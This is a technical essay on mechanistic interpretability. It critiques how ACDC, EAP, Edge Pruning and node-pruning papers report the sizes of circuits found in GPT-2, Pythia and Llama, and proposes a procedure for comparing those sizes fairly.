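A benchmark can apply one rule to every method, but most published circuit sizes come from papers that each chose their own rules. The table lists some of the better-known sizes. The first three date from 2022 to 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the two node-pruning circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues report the averages for Pythia.

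| Circuit | Unit | Size | Total | Ablation | Faithfulness reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI by hand, GPT-2 small (2022) | Heads | 26 | 144 | Mean | 87% of the logit difference |
| ACDC, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small (2023) | Edges | 68 | About 32,000 | Counterfactual | Headline result gives overlap with the manual circuit instead |
| Edge Pruning, GPT-2 small (2024) | Edges | Less than half of ACDC's or EAP's | About 32,000 | Counterfactual | Equal to theirs |
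| Node pruning, IOI, GPT-2 small (2025) | Heads; MLPs; edges | 34; 6; 6.3% | 144; 12; about 32,000 | Counterfactual | KL divergence of 0.47 |
| Node pruning, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small (2025) | Heads; MLPs; edges | 9; 6; 0.8% | 144; 12; about 32,000 | Counterfactual | KL divergence of 0.05 |
| ACDC, copying, Pythia-70M (2026) | Edges | 30.9% | 1,324 | Counterfactual | Accuracy of 0.42 |
| ACDC, copying, Pythia-1.4B (2026) | Edges | 2.8% | 80,581 | Counterfactual | Accuracy of 0.88 |

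Conmy and colleagues present the 68-edge circuit as evidence that ACDC recovers known results. The edges cover all five types of component in the manual circuit, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, so ACDC picked few wrong edges. But the edge count doesn't show how well the 68 edges do the task on their own, and any method can find a smaller circuit if the circuit is allowed to perform worse.

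### One search over blocks, heads and neurons

Haider and colleagues learn a mask for each layer's attention and each MLP as a whole (they call these blocks), for each head, and for each neuron. Their neurons are the 64 values that each head computes, the 3,072 hidden units of each MLP, and the 768 dimensions of each MLP's output. GPT-2 small then has about 55,000 masks. A unit with mask m passes on

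m · (activation on the original sentence) + (1 − m) · (activation on the altered sentence)

A mask of 1 keeps the unit and a mask of 0 is counterfactual ablation. Values in between allow the method to adjust all the masks together by gradient descent. It minimizes

(1 − λ) · (KL divergence + task loss) + λ · (expected share of masks left on)

The task loss is positive until the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by a fixed margin, and λ controls the penalty for keeping units. After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1. If a block's mask is 0, the method also removes all the block's heads and neurons, so the search can remove a whole layer of attention at once.

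Haider and colleagues compare their circuits with those found by EAP and Edge Pruning on IOI, Greater-Than and a pronoun task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They report the percentage of units removed, but the table gives the percentage that remain.

| Task and method | Heads | MLPs | MLP hidden units | Edges | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
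| IOI, EAP | 116 | 12 | 100% | 3.26% | 2.447 | 0.000 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 82 | 12 | 100% | 5.23% | 0.169 | 0.952 |
| IOI, node pruning | 34 | 6 | 26.4% | 6.27% | 0.466 | 0.958 |
| Pronouns, EAP | 106 | 12 | 100% | 6.26% | 0.148 | 0.903 |
| Pronouns, Edge Pruning | 40 | 12 | 100% | 1.12% | 0.070 | 0.988 |
| Pronouns, node pruning | 32 | 3 | 8.9% | 5.31% | 0.337 | 0.984 |
| Greater-Than, EAP | 113 | 12 | 100% | 4.05% | 0.086 | 0.971 |
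| Greater-Than, Edge Pruning | 36 | 12 | 100% | 1.25% | 0.044 | 0.970 |
| Greater-Than, node pruning | 9 | 6 | 9.1% | 0.79% | 0.048 | 0.992 |

On IOI, node pruning keeps the fewest heads of the three methods but the most edges. Haider and colleagues conclude that their circuits are substantially more compact. This is true of heads, MLPs and neurons on all three tasks, but true of edges only on Greater-Than. On the other two tasks, the Edge Pruning circuit has fewer edges, and its output is also closer to the full model's.

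### Do the percentages count the same things?

EAP and Edge Pruning select edges, so Haider and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which nodes are in the circuit. They treat a node as removed only if no edge enters or leaves it, and they count a head only if the circuit keeps its value input. They then search backwards from the final output and discard any node the search doesn't reach.

Under this rule, a head with one surviving connection counts as much as a head that keeps all of them, so an edge circuit can be tiny and still keep every node. For example, a circuit could consist of the edges from the input to every head's value and every MLP, plus all 157 edges into the final output. These 313 edges are 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small's graph, but the circuit would score 0% for both heads removed and MLPs removed.

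The figures for neurons are even harder to compare. EAP and Edge Pruning can't drop part of an MLP, so if they keep even one of its edges, all 3,072 of its hidden units count as kept. The 100% in the table therefore comes from the methods' granularity and doesn't show that their circuits need those units. Node pruning shows that GPT-2 small can still get 96% of the IOI prompts right with about three quarters of its MLP hidden units ablated, which the edge methods don't test.

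Haider and colleagues report in their abstract that their method removes 59.8% more neurons than earlier ones "in the least favorable setting". This figure is a difference in percentage points on IOI, where node pruning removes 59.9% of MLP output dimensions and DiscoGP, the method that Wei and colleagues applied to speech models, removes 0.1%. A neuron counts as removed by DiscoGP only if the method removes all its incoming weights. DiscoGP also uses zero ablation, which Haider and colleagues acknowledge limits the comparison.

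They convert their own circuits into edges by assuming that all the remaining nodes are fully connected. This appears to be the both-ends rule, because applying it to the numbers of heads and MLPs they list for each layer gives nearly the same percentages, while the outgoing-edge rule gives much larger ones.

| Node-pruning circuit | Reported | Both-ends rule | Outgoing-edge rule | Outgoing-edge rule, weighted |
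|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.27% | 1,964 edges (6.0%) | 9,214 edges (28.4%) | 19.0% |
| Pronouns | 5.31% | 1,658 edges (5.1%) | 8,615 edges (26.5%) | 16.1% |
| Greater-Than | 0.79% | 237 edges (0.7%) | 3,503 edges (10.8%) | 7.3% |

The last column uses MIB's weighting, except that each head counts as its 64 internal values rather than the 768 dimensions of its output.

Haider and colleagues call their edge counts conservative, and the counts are conservative in the sense that removing unneeded edges between the remaining nodes could only make the circuits smaller. But of the two conversion rules, they use the one that counts fewer edges, and on Greater-Than the choice of rule determines which method has the smaller circuit. The node-pruning circuit has about two thirds as many edges as the Edge Pruning circuit under the both-ends rule and nearly nine times as many under the outgoing-edge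 rule.

They also pruned edges inside their node circuits, which left 2.9% of edges on IOI and 1.2% on pronouns. DiscoGP keeps fewer on IOI (1.5%) and Edge Pruning keeps slightly fewer on pronouns (1.12%), which contradicts their claim that they beat the baselines. The experiment still suggests that the IOI node circuit contained about twice as many edges as it needed.

### What a head count leaves open

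Suppose a paper reports only that its circuit in GPT-2 small has 28 heads. With the Q/K/V split, the outgoing-edge rule gives 796 edges (2.4% of the graph) if the heads are in the latest possible layers and 10,712 edges (33%) if they are in the earliest. The both-ends rule gives a narrower range of 833 to 1,187 edges, depending on how many heads share a layer, if the circuit includes the input and the final output but no MLPs.

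Two published circuits can differ much more in edges than in heads. The manual IOI circuit has 26 heads with 3,641 outgoing edges in total. The node-pruning circuit for IOI has 34 heads with 7,468 outgoing edges, so it has 31% more heads but about twice as many edges. Nearly half of those 7,468 edges leave the circuit's nine heads in layer 0, where the manual circuit has only two heads.

Circuits with a similar number of heads can contain different heads. The node-pruning circuit has no heads in layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, where the manual circuit has eight, so it can include at most 18 of the 26 manual heads. This may be partly because a block mask removes 12 heads together, useful or not. The two circuits were also tested differently. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running and specified token positions, while Haider and colleagues ablated half of the MLPs and seem to have treated all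 positions alike.

Circuits with the same number of MLPs can also differ in size. Node pruning keeps six MLPs on both IOI and Greater-Than, but those MLPs contain 9,735 active hidden units on IOI and 3,366 on Greater-Than.

Even the number of heads in one circuit can be uncertain. In the main comparison in Haider and colleagues' paper, Edge Pruning removes 75% of the heads on Greater-Than, which leaves 36, but the paper's layer-by-layer list for the same method and task adds up to 74. On the pronoun task, the corresponding figures are 40 and 36. Node pruning keeps the fewest heads on Greater-Than, nine, whichever figure is right, but Edge Pruning keeps either four or about eight times as many.

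Percentages of heads, like percentages of edges, can mislead when the model changes. On IOI, node pruning removes 76.4% of the heads in GPT-2 small, 88.7% in Llama-3.2-1B and 91.0% in Llama-3.1 8B. Haider and colleagues take the results for the two Llama models as a sign that larger models contain more redundancy. But the number of heads left in the circuit rises from 34 to 58 to 92 across the three models.

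### Did Edge Pruning halve the size of circuits?

Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning in 2024. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the method found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half as many edges as ACDC and EAP circuits at equal faithfulness. This comparison is easier to interpret than an edge count alone because one group ran all the methods and compared circuits that worked about equally well.

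Later results support the comparison with EAP on two of three tasks. In Haider and colleagues' experiments, the Edge Pruning circuit has less than a fifth of the EAP circuit's edges on the pronoun task and less than a third on Greater-Than, with about half the KL divergence on both. On IOI, the Edge Pruning circuit has more edges, but the EAP circuit gets none of the prompts right, so its smaller size is not an advantage.

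The evidence on ACDC is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested Edge Pruning circuits for IOI with 256 to 268 edges, about two thirds as many as the ACDC circuit they tested. The Edge Pruning circuits are also more faithful than the ACDC circuit under counterfactual ablation, so one that was only as faithful as the ACDC circuit might have been even smaller.

Zhang and colleagues' Edge Pruning circuits are also much smaller than the one in Haider and colleagues' paper, which has about 1,700 edges. One circuit has more than six times as many edges as the other, even though the method, model and task are the same. The reported size of an Edge Pruning circuit for IOI therefore depends heavily on how the researchers ran the method.

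### Thresholds, clean-up and repeated runs

Most search methods have a setting that controls circuit size, such as the pruning threshold in ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times the next. The thresholds just above and below the one they chose produced circuits that differed in size by a factor of two to three. The published size therefore depends on their choice of threshold, and another group could reasonably have chosen a different one.

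For node pruning the setting is λ, which Haider and colleagues chose separately for each task and model after a few preliminary runs, using values from 0.7 to 0.95. Performance in GPT-2 is stable up to a λ of 0.975 and then drops sharply, whereas in Llama-3.2-1B the drop comes at about 0.85. Their results for GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, suggest that the masks that do the pruning may differ between models. The Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 XL keeps attention in only four of 48 layers, but keeps all 25 heads in each. The KL divergence between its output and the full model's is about a tenth of that for the nine-head circuit in GPT-2 small, so stronger sparsity pressure might have removed many of the XL circuit's 100 heads.

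The prompts affect size as well. With the same threshold on the copying task, ACDC keeps 3.2% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B when the words are relatively rare and 2.5% when they are very common. Conmy and colleagues also found one case where ACDC's results depended on the order in which it tested a node's incoming edges.

Some researchers delete dead ends, and edges with no path from the input, before they count. In Haider and colleagues' IOI circuit, the outgoing-edge rule gives 9,214 edges and the both-ends rule gives 1,964, and the difference is entirely dead ends. Haider and colleagues describe a clean-up for the edge methods' node counts but not for their edge counts, so the EAP and Edge Pruning percentages may include edges that do nothing.

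Repeating an extraction seems to change which edges a circuit contains more than how many it contains. The Pythia-1.4B circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to choose their threshold has 2.6% of the graph's edges, close to the average of 2.8% over their 15 later extractions. But the circuits from different runs share few of their edges, and even a rerun with the same random seed can return a slightly different circuit.

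The reported size then depends on how researchers combine their runs. Based on the published overlaps, combining three Pythia-1.4B circuits of about 2,250 edges each would give roughly 950 edges if researchers kept only those found in all three, 1,900 if they kept those found in at least two, and 4,000 if they kept every edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend the second option.

Haider and colleagues repeated their node-pruning search for the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B with five random seeds and found very similar heads and layers each time. This is some evidence that component choices are more reproducible than edge choices, but the test was easier than the ACDC one. The five runs changed only the starting values of the masks, whereas each ACDC run also used new prompts.

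Two circuits of similar size can also behave differently. Haider and colleagues used different node circuits in their edge-pruning experiment and their main comparison. On IOI, the two circuits have 6.6% and 6.3% of the edges, but logit differences of 7.9 and 5.0. The task loss may help explain such high values, since it rewards a circuit for scoring the right answer well above the wrong one, even on prompts where the full model doesn't.

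### How to compare two reported sizes

1. Check that both circuits come from the same model and the same task, with the same kind of altered prompt.
2. Put both circuits in one graph, with the same nodes and the same treatment of queries, keys, values and token positions.
3. Convert any node circuit with the both-ends rule, then delete dead ends from both circuits.
4. Test both circuits at edge level with the same ablation and the same measure of faithfulness.
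5. Compare the sizes. If one circuit has fewer edges and is at least as faithful, it is the more compact of the two. If it has fewer edges but is less faithful, the comparison needs further circuits from each method until their faithfulness matches.
6. Before drawing a conclusion about the methods themselves, repeat both searches with several settings and several runs.

This procedure does not count neurons removed inside a component. Claims about neurons require a separate comparison with another method that can remove them.

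Steps 2 to 4 require the full list of edges in each circuit. Without those lists, a pair of published sizes can pass only if the same researchers produced both under the same rules. In the table at the start of this section, no pair from different papers passes.

| Pair | Does it pass? | Result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP-IG, copying, Pythia-1.4B | Yes | The ACDC circuit has a fifth of the edges and higher accuracy (0.88 against 0.60) |
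| Edge Pruning and EAP, pronouns and Greater-Than | Yes, if dead ends are few | Edge Pruning has fewer edges and lower KL divergence on both |
| Edge Pruning and node pruning, pronouns | Yes, for edges only | Edge Pruning has about a fifth of the edges and lower KL divergence |
| Edge Pruning and node pruning, Greater-Than | Undecided | Node pruning has fewer edges but slightly higher KL divergence |
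| Manual and node-pruning circuits, IOI | No | Different ablations, and the manual circuit leaves all MLPs running |
| ACDC's 68 edges and node pruning, Greater-Than | No | No matching faithfulness score for the 68 edges |
| ACDC in Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B | No | Different models with different graphs |

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC by enlarging the EAP-IG circuits until they reached at least half of the full model's accuracy. The enlarged circuits had 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's, depending on the model, and were still less accurate. These sizes can be compared without conversion because both methods select edges and the researchers ran them on the same graph.

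For other researchers to apply the procedure, a paper needs to report:

- the number of units of each kind in the circuit and in the whole graph, with the rules for drawing the graph;
- any conversion between nodes and edges, and any clean-up before counting;
- the ablation, the altered prompts, and whether the test ablates nodes or edges;
- the circuit's score along with the scores of the full model and the empty circuit;
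- the setting that controls size, with the sizes and scores at neighbouring settings;
- the number of runs, the spread of sizes, and how the researchers combined the runs;
- the circuit itself, as a file that lists every selected node or edge.

The circuit file matters most because, with access to the model and prompts, other researchers can use it to recalculate the circuit's size under any counting rule and repeat the faithfulness test.
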